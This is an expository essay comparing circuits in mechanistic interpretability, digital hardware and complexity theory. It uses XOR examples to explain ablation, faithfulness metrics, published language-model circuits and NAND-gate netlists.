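# Circuits in Mechanistic Interpretability, Digital Hardware and Complexity Theory

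## Three kinds of circuit and a common example

The word "circuit" has three meanings in computing. Engineers use it for a physical arrangement of logic gates and storage elements, or hardware circuit. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by how hard they are to compute, use it for a mathematical diagram of logic gates, or Boolean circuit, which need not be physically built. Since 2020 it has also meant a part of a trained neural network that researchers claim accounts for something the network does. We can call this an "interpretability circuit", because the usage comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

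All three kinds of circuit consist of small operations joined by one-way connections, so results about one kind might apply to another. Complexity theorists have proved limits on what shallow Boolean circuits can compute, and these limits might also apply to language models. Chip designers have software that proves two hardware circuits equivalent, and the same software could perhaps test a claim about a neural network. The general question is which conclusions about one kind of circuit hold for another, and under what conditions. Answering it requires some background on functions, graphs and networks, and it helps to have a small example that exists in all three forms. We use exclusive-or (XOR), the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

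### Functions and the circuits that compute them

A Boolean function takes a fixed number n of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns a single bit. There are 2^n possible inputs, so a truth table with 2^n rows can list the function's output for every input. Each output can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions of n bits. That makes 16 functions for two bits, 256 for three, and more than four billion for five.

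A truth table specifies the output for every input, but not the method for computing it. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* similarly distinguishes a function, which describes what the output should be, from a circuit or program, which describes how to compute it. Any number of circuits or programs can compute the same function.

The standard way to write down such an implementation is as a directed acyclic graph. A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by lines (edges). In a directed acyclic graph, every edge is an arrow and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Each node represents an operation, and the arrows carry values between nodes. Because no value depends on itself, one can list the nodes so that each comes after everything it needs, and compute them in that order. *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2007) introduces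 a Boolean circuit as a graph of this kind whose operations are OR, AND and NOT. Its first example is a circuit for XOR.

The link between logic and physical switches is older than complexity theory. In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, a paper drawn from his MIT master's thesis, Claude Shannon (1938) studied relays, the electrically operated switches that controlled telephone exchanges and industrial motors. He wrote 0 for a closed path and 1 for an open one. Two switches in series form an open path if either is open, so a series connection behaves like OR. Two in parallel form an open path only if both are open, so a parallel connection behaves like AND. Switches therefore followed the same algebra that logicians already used for true and false propositions. An engineer could write a circuit's intended behaviour as an equation, simplify it and read the wiring off the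 result.

Much of the paper is about finding circuits that implement a given function with few components. One of Shannon's examples is a relay that should operate when exactly one, three or all of four other relays operate. Direct simplification gave him a circuit with 20 contacts. A method for functions that depend only on how many inputs are on reduced this to 15, and a further trick reduced it to 14.

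XOR was Shannon's hard case. On n bits, XOR, also called parity, equals 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. It describes a light that any of n wall switches can turn on or off. Using only series and parallel connections and splitting the function on one variable at a time, Shannon needed 3·2^(n−1) − 2 contacts, which is 22 for four variables and 1,534 for ten. With more general connections, 4(n−1) contacts were enough, or 12 and 36. He mistakenly believed he had proved that the larger figure was the minimum for series-parallel circuits. His argument considered only splits on a single variable. A four-variable circuit can instead compute the XOR of the first two variables and the XOR of the last two, then XOR the results. This uses each pair's XOR once and its negation once, so it needs four subcircuits of four contacts each, or 16 contacts rather than 22. Proving that no smaller circuit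 exists is far harder than exhibiting a circuit, and this difficulty recurs in every field that uses the word "circuit".

In *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, Bullynck (2019) finds that others besides Shannon were working on switching theory, and that engineers found the algebra usable in only a small number of situations, alongside other techniques and their own know-how. This complicates the usual account, in which Shannon's thesis transformed circuit design. One limit is visible in the thesis itself, where a relay can hold itself closed after the signal that closed it has gone, and its equation then has the same variable on both sides. Such a circuit has memory, and its graph has a loop. Hardware circuits therefore need not be acyclic, and anything proved only for acyclic graphs applies at most to their loop-free parts.

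### From logical neurons to trained networks

Five years after Shannon, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts applied the same logic to the brain in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that their paper has become a landmark in histories of cybernetics. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once, and that a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing. The firing of a neuron then corresponds to a proposition being true. They drew small nets for OR, AND and "this AND NOT that", and showed how to combine them into larger ones. Nets without loops can realise any logical expression that is false when all its inputs are false. This includes XOR but excludes NOT on its own, because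 a neuron cannot fire without excitatory input.

McCulloch and Pitts called their networks of neurons "nets". They used "circuits" in one proof, for chains of neurons that run from a cell back to itself, which is nearly the opposite of the acyclic sense. Two of their remarks are directly relevant to later work. They observed that an indefinite number of differently wired nets realise any given expression. They also showed that a fictitious net of fixed neurons could replace a nervous system that learns and behave the same way, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They took learning to be an enduring change in the real net that can survive sleep and even coma, whereas the connections and thresholds of the fictitious net never change.

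Modern artificial networks keep the wiring but drop the all-or-none rule. A typical unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The unit's output, called its activation, depends on the input.

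Language models mostly use an architecture known as the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, layer ℓ makes two additions:

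h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and the formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information between token positions. From the stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds the correspondingly weighted average of the values, mapped back to d numbers, to the stream. The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately:

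MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The components only add to the stream, so its content at any depth is the original token vectors plus the sum of everything heads and MLPs have written so far. A component can therefore read the output of any earlier component, not just those immediately before it.

The heads and MLP layers can be treated as nodes in a graph, with an arrow from each to every later one that can read its output. This graph is directed and acyclic for any single run of the model. (When a model writes text, it feeds each new token back in as input, but that loop lies outside the single run.) The nodes could also be individual neurons, or features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, often as directions in its activations. A chip comes with a definite list of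 gates, but the analyst of a trained network first has to decide what its parts are.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, introduced the word "circuit" for such graphs. Working at OpenAI on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, they defined a circuit as a subgraph consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. They reported finding circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features. The essay draws its comparisons from cell biology and neuroscience, although its vocabulary sounds electronic. It takes the term "circuit motif", for a pattern that recurs across circuits, from systems biology. The shared word "circuit" is therefore weak evidence that results about logic gates apply to these circuits.

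*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the spread of this usage from the series of articles that began with *Zoom In* and ran until April 2021 to a second series, on transformers, which members of the group wrote after moving to the AI company Anthropic. The meaning also shifted slightly. Olah and colleagues had described circuits in terms of features and weights, while Saphra and Wiegreffe describe them as groups of components that closely replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task, which makes matching behaviour part of the idea.

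The relationship between a function and its implementations also raises different questions in each field. A chip designer usually has both and needs to know that they agree. A complexity theorist has the function and asks whether any small implementation exists. An interpretability researcher has a network that already implements something and wants to know what it computes and which of the many possible methods it uses. A correct answer to one of these questions may not help with the others.

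### XOR in three forms

With logic gates, the XOR of bits a and b is

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

that is, at least one of them but not both.

The second form uses threshold gates, which are closely related to the McCulloch–Pitts neuron. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. Gate h₁ outputs 1 when a + b ≥ 1, gate h₂ when a + b ≥ 2, and the output gate when h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1.

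With ReLU units, XOR is

ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

This is a very small case of the MLP formula. Both hidden units give a and b weight 1, their biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2. Since there are only four possible inputs, checking all of them is a complete proof that the three forms agree:

| a | b | a OR b, also h₁ | a AND b, also h₂ | Output of gates and of threshold gates | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output of ReLU units |
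|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden units are necessary because a single threshold gate cannot compute XOR. Suppose one did, with weights u and v and threshold t. It must not fire on (0, 0), so t is greater than 0. It must fire on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so u and v are each at least t. Then u + v is at least 2t, which exceeds t, so the gate also fires on (1, 1), where XOR is 0. Arguments of this type have a long history. Barez and colleagues point to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1969 studied which functions particular network architectures could not represent.

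The table also shows that the gate and threshold versions match part for part: h₁ is the OR gate, h₂ is the AND gate, and the negative weight on h₂ acts as NOT. The ReLU version matches less closely. Its second unit agrees with AND on every row, but its first unit counts the ones, outputting 0, 1 or 2. The network computes XOR correctly even though none of its units computes the OR in the gate formula.

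Nor is this the only way to do it with two ReLU units. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and later units respond to both, an arrangement that they credit with "XOR like properties". Reduced to two bits, the idea becomes

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The first unit fires when a is 1 and b is 0, the second fires when b is 1 and a is 0, and their sum is again XOR on all four inputs. This is Shannon's definition of XOR, (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), with ReLU units in place of contacts. No test that feeds in bits and reads only the output can distinguish this circuit from the counting version, but their hidden activations differ. On the input (1, 1), the counting units output 2 and 1, while these two both output 0.

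The two ReLU networks can also differ in output when the inputs are not bits. At a = b = ½, the counting version gives 1 and the inhibiting version gives 0. Logic gates never receive ½ as an input, but activations in a trained network are real numbers, so the case can easily arise there. The four rows of the truth table prove the networks equivalent only on bits.

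## Circuits in interpretability

Each of the two ReLU networks for XOR has two hidden units, so an analyst can explain every part of it. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, and nobody can explain all of them together. Circuit analysis relies on the hypothesis that a small part of such a network accounts for most of any one behaviour. Testing this hypothesis requires a way to run that part without the rest.

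### Running part of a network

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a circuit C as a subgraph of the network's computational graph G that contains G's input and output nodes and some of the edges that connect them. The edges left out, together with their nodes, form the complement of C.

A subgraph cannot run as it stands. If a node normally receives four inputs and the circuit keeps only one of those edges, the node still needs three other values. Researchers supply them by ablation: they run the whole network on an input x but overwrite every value that comes from outside C. With α standing for the full set of substitute values, the circuit computes the function

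f_C(x | complement = α)

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the same thing in causal inference notation as M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside C, where M is the model and ã is the substitute value. If C is all of G, nothing is overwritten and f_C is the model. For any smaller C, f_C depends on both C and α.

The counting network for XOR shows how much α can matter. Its formula is ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). Suppose someone claims that the first hidden unit alone is the circuit. The complement is then the second unit, α is a single number, and on bits the circuit computes a + b − 2α:

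| a | b | XOR | α = 0 | α = ¼ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

Setting α to 0 deletes the second unit. Setting it to ¼ replaces the unit's output with its average over the four inputs, and setting it to 1 replaces it with the unit's output on (1, 1). The same one-unit circuit is right on three rows when α is 0, on none when α is ¼, and on one when α is 1.

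The ranking also depends on how we score the circuit. Setting α = 0 gives the most exact matches, but α = ¼ gives a lower mean squared error (¾ instead of 1). If the input (1, 1) never occurs, the second unit always outputs 0, so its average is also 0 and the one-unit circuit matches the full network exactly. If the analyst treats the hidden layer as a single node, there is no circuit smaller than the full network.

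### Four choices behind a claim

A claim about an interpretability circuit is therefore incomplete until it fixes a granularity, an input distribution, an ablation value and a metric.

Granularity is the choice of nodes and edges, and the most common nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. The analyst also decides whether to overwrite nodes or edges. Overwriting a node's output changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of them receives. The analyst can also overwrite whole paths from input to output, but Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

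The input distribution determines which behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain. Shi and colleagues define a task as a dataset and a score. In their example, the prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the score is the probability the model assigns to two-digit endings above 73 minus the probability it assigns to the rest.

The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its activation to zero. Zero is arbitrary, though, because later components may depend on the activation's usual level as if it were a constant. Both zero ablation and adding random noise to the input can push the network into states it never enters in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, replaces it with the value from a run on a different prompt. Both remove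 only the information that varies across the reference prompts.

Copying activations between paired prompts can miss parts of a circuit that handle information the prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes a task in which a model has to remember whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so copying activations from one to the other leaves the name intact, and the test would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

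The metric compares the circuit's output with the model's. It may be the difference between two logits (the model's raw scores for candidate next tokens), the share of correct answers, or a distance between the two probability distributions over all tokens. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation method by six settings, which include the token positions and the direction of the replacement but not the metric. They tabulated seven published studies and found that no two used the same six settings.

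### Four kinds of circuit

Published definitions differ most in granularity and in the inputs they cover. Olah and colleagues worked with features and the weights between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used attention heads, a coarser unit, and chose them by ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used features again in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), but drew a separate graph for each prompt. Gao and colleagues used finer units, individual neurons and channels (a channel is one number in a vector).

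| Work | Nodes | Edges | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Features of an image classifier | Weights between features | No fixed task |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention heads at given token positions | Effects of one head on another | Sentences from 15 templates |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Features active on the prompt | Linear effects between features | One prompt |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, attention channels, reads and writes of residual channels | Nonzero weights | Prompts for one task |

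Wang and colleagues found the most studied circuit in a language model, in GPT-2 small, and later work modeled its evaluations on theirs. The model has to predict the next word after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

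The circuit has 26 heads that together implement a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name is a repeat and record where it first occurred. Another group moves this information to the last position, where it reduces the "name mover" heads' attention to John. The name movers then attend mainly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

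The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they replaced a head's effect on the components already identified with the effect it has when the model runs on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and kept the heads for which this changed the logit difference most. For the final evaluation they used mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

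"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification. It tests those heads with all of the model's MLPs, embeddings and normalisation steps left intact. The list of 26 heads is incomplete, because the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit on three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and C \ K is the circuit without a set of nodes K.

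A circuit C is faithful to a model M if the difference in their performance, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. For the 26 heads, the difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete when the model has redundant parts. If a model runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and combines them with an OR, either subcircuit is faithful by itself, although the model uses both. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

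Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For every set K of nodes in C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model behave similarly when the same nodes are removed from both. In the OR example, removing the one subcircuit that the analyst found destroys the circuit but leaves the model working. There are exponentially many sets K, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random sets, and sets made of one whole class of heads, gave small differences. The circuit failed the hardest test, a greedy search that built K node by node to maximize the difference. The difference reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the sets the search found had no obvious interpretation.

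Minimality requires every node to matter in some situation. For each node v in C, there should be a set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Removing K accounts for redundancy, since a node in one of two parallel subcircuits matters only once the other is gone. Every head in the indirect-object circuit met this criterion with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar. This is one of several notions of minimality, and it does not show that the circuit is the smallest or the only one.

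Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that write against the correct answer. The simpler circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone, even though random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

### Features on a single prompt

An attention head often does several jobs, so a circuit made of heads may lump together unrelated computations. Sparse autoencoders provide finer units. These auxiliary networks express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Circuits made of these features can be unwieldy, however. Gao and colleagues cite one method whose circuits have thousands of nodes and hundreds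 of thousands of edges.

Each attribution graph covers only one prompt, which limits its size. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using sparse features, each of which can write to several later layers. They then fix the attention weights at their values for the prompt. With these weights fixed, the effect of one active feature on another is linear and equals the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number. These products are the graph's edge weights.

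In the notation above, C is now a subgraph of a substitute network's graph, and the input distribution is a single prompt. The method works on production models and for a variety of behaviours. But Gao and colleagues object that it leaves attention patterns partly unexplained, and that the weights between features are too noisy to give a clean circuit without reference to a particular prompt.

There is also some evidence that the substitute can get the mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could turn a deep circuit with several steps into a sum of shallow one-step circuits that behaves the same way. For example, a chain in which A activates B and B activates C might appear as two direct effects of A. It is unclear how often this happens in large models, and checking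 whether the outputs match would not reveal it.

Circuit tracing may not always require learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly on the neurons. This avoids one possible source of error because the nodes are part of the original model.

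### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Gao and colleagues instead changed the model, training transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average over the training data. At any given level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model with a similar training loss.

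The simplest example closes a string. The opening token is either `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes:

| Stage | Nodes | What they carry |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer, reads | Residual channels 205 and 207 | Information from the opening token's embedding |
| First MLP layer, neurons | Neurons 863 and 2790 | Responses to the two kinds of quote |
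| First MLP layer, writes | Residual channels 985 and 460 | 985 is positive for either quote; 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
| Attention in layer 10, reads | Residual channels 985 and 460 | The same two signals |
| Attention head 82 | One key, one value and one query channel | Key from 985, value from 460, constant query |
| Attention in layer 10, write | Residual channel 83 | The type of the opening quote, now at the last position |

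Reading and writing a residual channel count as separate nodes, which is why 985 and 460 appear twice.

The attention step works as follows. Let k_i and v_i be the key and value at position i, and let q be the query at the last token. Apart from a fixed scaling, head 82 gives position i the weight

w_i = e^(q·k_i) / Σ_j e^(q·k_j)

and outputs Σ_i w_i v_i. The query is always about the same positive number, and the key is large only at the opening quote, so most of the weight goes there. The head therefore copies the value from that position, positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, into channel 83. The sign of channel 83 decides which closing token the model favours.

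This circuit has nine edges, each a nonzero weight. The attention step uses three: from 985 to the key, from 460 to the value, and from the value to 83. The query has none because it is constant. The other six are inside the MLP. To check that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all their training data. This raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did.

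This looks much like a logic circuit, with one signal for "a quote opened here" and another for its type. But the nodes carry real numbers, and a description in terms of true and false can miss failures that depend on their size. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a nested Python list with one bracket or two. One of its heads averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding tokens, and the size of this average represents the depth of nesting. A later head compares it with a threshold. Because an average shrinks as tokens are added, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would cause the model to make a mistake, and it did, even with the whole network intact.

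They also tried to force every node in their circuits to take only two values. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but not for all. One node in the bracket circuit takes three meaningful values, for tokens outside a list, in a list and in a nested list.

The quote circuit is also specific to its task. Its two neurons, its query–key pair and its value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 presumably matter for other inputs, but the circuit does not explain what they do. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that one component can have different functions on different inputs, so it attempts to explain single weights over the whole training distribution, using a language model to automate the work.

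Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models that yield these clean circuits take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. They do not expect sparse models to match the ability of frontier models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapped the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. This result is encouraging, but it tests only one signal in a four-layer model and falls far short of a circuit for the dense model.

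### How published circuits fare under test

Miller and colleagues kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied only how it was tested. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit by edges, so ablating edges should match their hypothesis better. With that change, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating at specific ones. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averages.

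The results also varied widely between prompts, and on some the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

A second experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that there may be no single correct ablation method for researchers to adopt as a standard. They used a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program that outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, whereas resampling preserves it, so the edge can be left out. Each result is correct for a different question. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods with resampling but graded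 them against the circuit for zero ablation, which lowered their scores. All three scored perfectly when graded against the circuit for resampling.

Even a fair score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues supplied comparisons by sampling. They took six circuits from the literature, two of them compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers, and applied three strict statistical tests:

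- Equivalence: on random inputs, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the reverse.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should carry no information about the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should do more damage than removing an edge from a random path that the testers had added to the circuit.

The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. Two of the other four came from very small transformers. The one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The indirect-object and "greater than" circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's edges without making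 either circuit less faithful.

Both passes and failures need cautious interpretation. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model, but not by how much, so a circuit that always does slightly worse will fail, while one with large but balanced errors can pass. Passing means only that the test found no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real one. In their less strict tests, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than randomly sampled circuits 90% the size of the full model. The GPT-2 circuits therefore contain something specific to their tasks, though they also contain much that is unnecessary.

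Since 2025, researchers have had shared benchmarks. *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding circuits rather than individual circuits. It has each method produce circuits of increasing size and measures the faithfulness f of each, scaled so that 1 means a match with the full model. If C_k is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the network, the two scores are

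CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, increases with any departure from the model's performance, including doing better than it. If f is 1.2 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.8 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a method that matches the model at every size, but CMD is 0.2 instead of 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the organisers' report on a competition based on the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the components that help a model succeed and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, including its flaws.

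*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. The method adds these components to its small circuits early, which lowers f and worsens its score. The benchmarks make methods comparable, but they do not remove the dependence on ablation and metric that Miller and colleagues described.

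Gao and colleagues showed that deleting the few nodes in a weight-sparse circuit badly damages the model's performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient under mean ablation. They do not claim that the circuits are fully faithful. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, requires that any two values with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable, and that any node the analyst calls irrelevant can take any value it has during normal use. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully meet this standard, and that in early results the requirement on irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. (Causal abstraction, a related theory, defines precisely how a claimed meaning is linked to a network's values.) In February 2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, an independent replication, reproduced the main results but presented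 evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's true computations.

All of these tests also use only samples of prompts and substitute values, so the circuit and the model could still disagree on an untested input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to prove that the two agree over a continuous region of inputs or substitute values, so far only for vision models.

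## Circuits in digital hardware

An interpretability researcher has to choose how finely to describe a circuit. A chip designer can also work at several levels of detail, from single transistors to whole adders, but the descriptions at different levels agree exactly, and software converts one into another. This works because every wire in a digital chip carries a bit, whereas an activation in a neural network can be any number.

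### From transistors to a specification

A transistor is a switch with three terminals, where the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. In CMOS, the most common chip technology, four transistors make a NAND gate, which computes NOT (a AND b). Two of them form a series path from the output to ground, which conducts only when both inputs are 1 and then pulls the output down to 0. The other two form parallel paths from the power supply to the output, and when either input is 0, at least one of these conducts and pulls the output up to 1. Shannon found the same series and parallel logic in relays.

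NAND gates alone can compute any Boolean function. Four of them compute the XOR of two bits p and x:

n₁ = NAND(p, x)

n₂ = NAND(p, n₁)

n₃ = NAND(x, n₁)

d = NAND(n₂, n₃)

This list of gates, with the signals that join them, is a netlist. One level up, a register-transfer description specifies registers, which store bits, and the operations that compute their next values. Suppose d feeds a one-bit register whose output is p. The register copies its input to its output at each tick of a clock, so one line describes the whole design: at each tick, p becomes p XOR x. The specification defines the circuit's intended behavior without referring to registers or gates. If p starts at 0, it should equal 1 whenever an odd number of 1s has arrived on x. This is the parity function again, with the bits arriving one at a time.

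Real processors have the same layers. In the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, the byte-wide adder consists of one-bit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording (2017) studied this chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Another team had photographed the silicon of a nearly identical chip and worked out a netlist of 3,510 transistors, accurate enough to run video games in simulation. Modern chips can have billions of transistors, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on recovering netlists from chips and working out their function.

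Designers usually write the register-transfer description and let software produce the gates. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, from the documentation of the open-source program Yosys, describes implementation as a search for a functionally equivalent description at a lower level. Synthesis automates this search. At the gate level, the software simplifies the netlist and then maps it to the physically available types of gate. If only NAND gates are available, for instance, it can replace the XOR formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) with the four gates above.

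The simplest method of logic synthesis writes a function as an OR of ANDs, but the number of ANDs can grow exponentially with the number of input bits. Parity, for example, needs a separate AND term for every input with an odd number of 1s, and no two of these terms can merge, so ten bits require 512 terms. A chain of nine XORs computes the same function with 36 NAND gates.

Synthesis must preserve the output for every allowed input, which equivalence checkers can verify, but it doesn't have to preserve the intermediate signals. For example, the original XOR formula computes a OR b as an intermediate value, but no wire in the NAND version carries it.

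### Circuits with and without memory

The four NAND gates form a combinational circuit, whose outputs depend only on its current inputs. Adding the register makes the circuit sequential, because its outputs also depend on a stored bit.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *L02*, a lecture on the digital abstraction, gives three rules for building large combinational circuits. Every component must be combinational. Every component input must connect to exactly one source, which can be a system input, another component's output or a constant. The connections must not contain a directed cycle. A circuit that follows these rules is itself combinational, and its delay is at most the sum of the component delays along the slowest path.

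The parity circuit breaks the third rule, since d depends on p and the next p depends on d. But p stays fixed between ticks, so a designer can cut the loop at the register. The remaining circuit is acyclic and computes the next p from p and x. The clock only has to be slow enough for the signals to settle before each tick. The 6502 works the same way on a larger scale, repeatedly reading an instruction and updating its registers.

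A single forward pass of a transformer resembles a combinational circuit, while text generation resembles a sequential circuit whose stored state is the text so far. A result about acyclic circuits can therefore apply to the choice of one token but not to a long generated answer.

### Why a voltage can stand for a bit

Voltages vary continuously, and every component adds some error. The MIT lecture illustrates the problem with a black-and-white picture, in which a voltage between 0 and 1 represents the brightness of each point. The picture passes through a chain of blocks, some of which copy the voltage V while others invert it to 1 − V. With an even number of inverters the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred. If a block outputs V + ε instead of V, the result is a valid voltage for a slightly different picture, so no later block can detect the error, and errors accumulate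 as the chain gets longer.

Digital circuits avoid this by using only two ranges of voltage, one for 0 and one for 1, with a forbidden zone between them. The ranges for outputs are narrower than those for inputs. With V_OL and V_OH for the output limits of 0 and 1, and V_IL and V_IH for the input limits, the rule is

V_OL < V_IL < V_IH < V_OH

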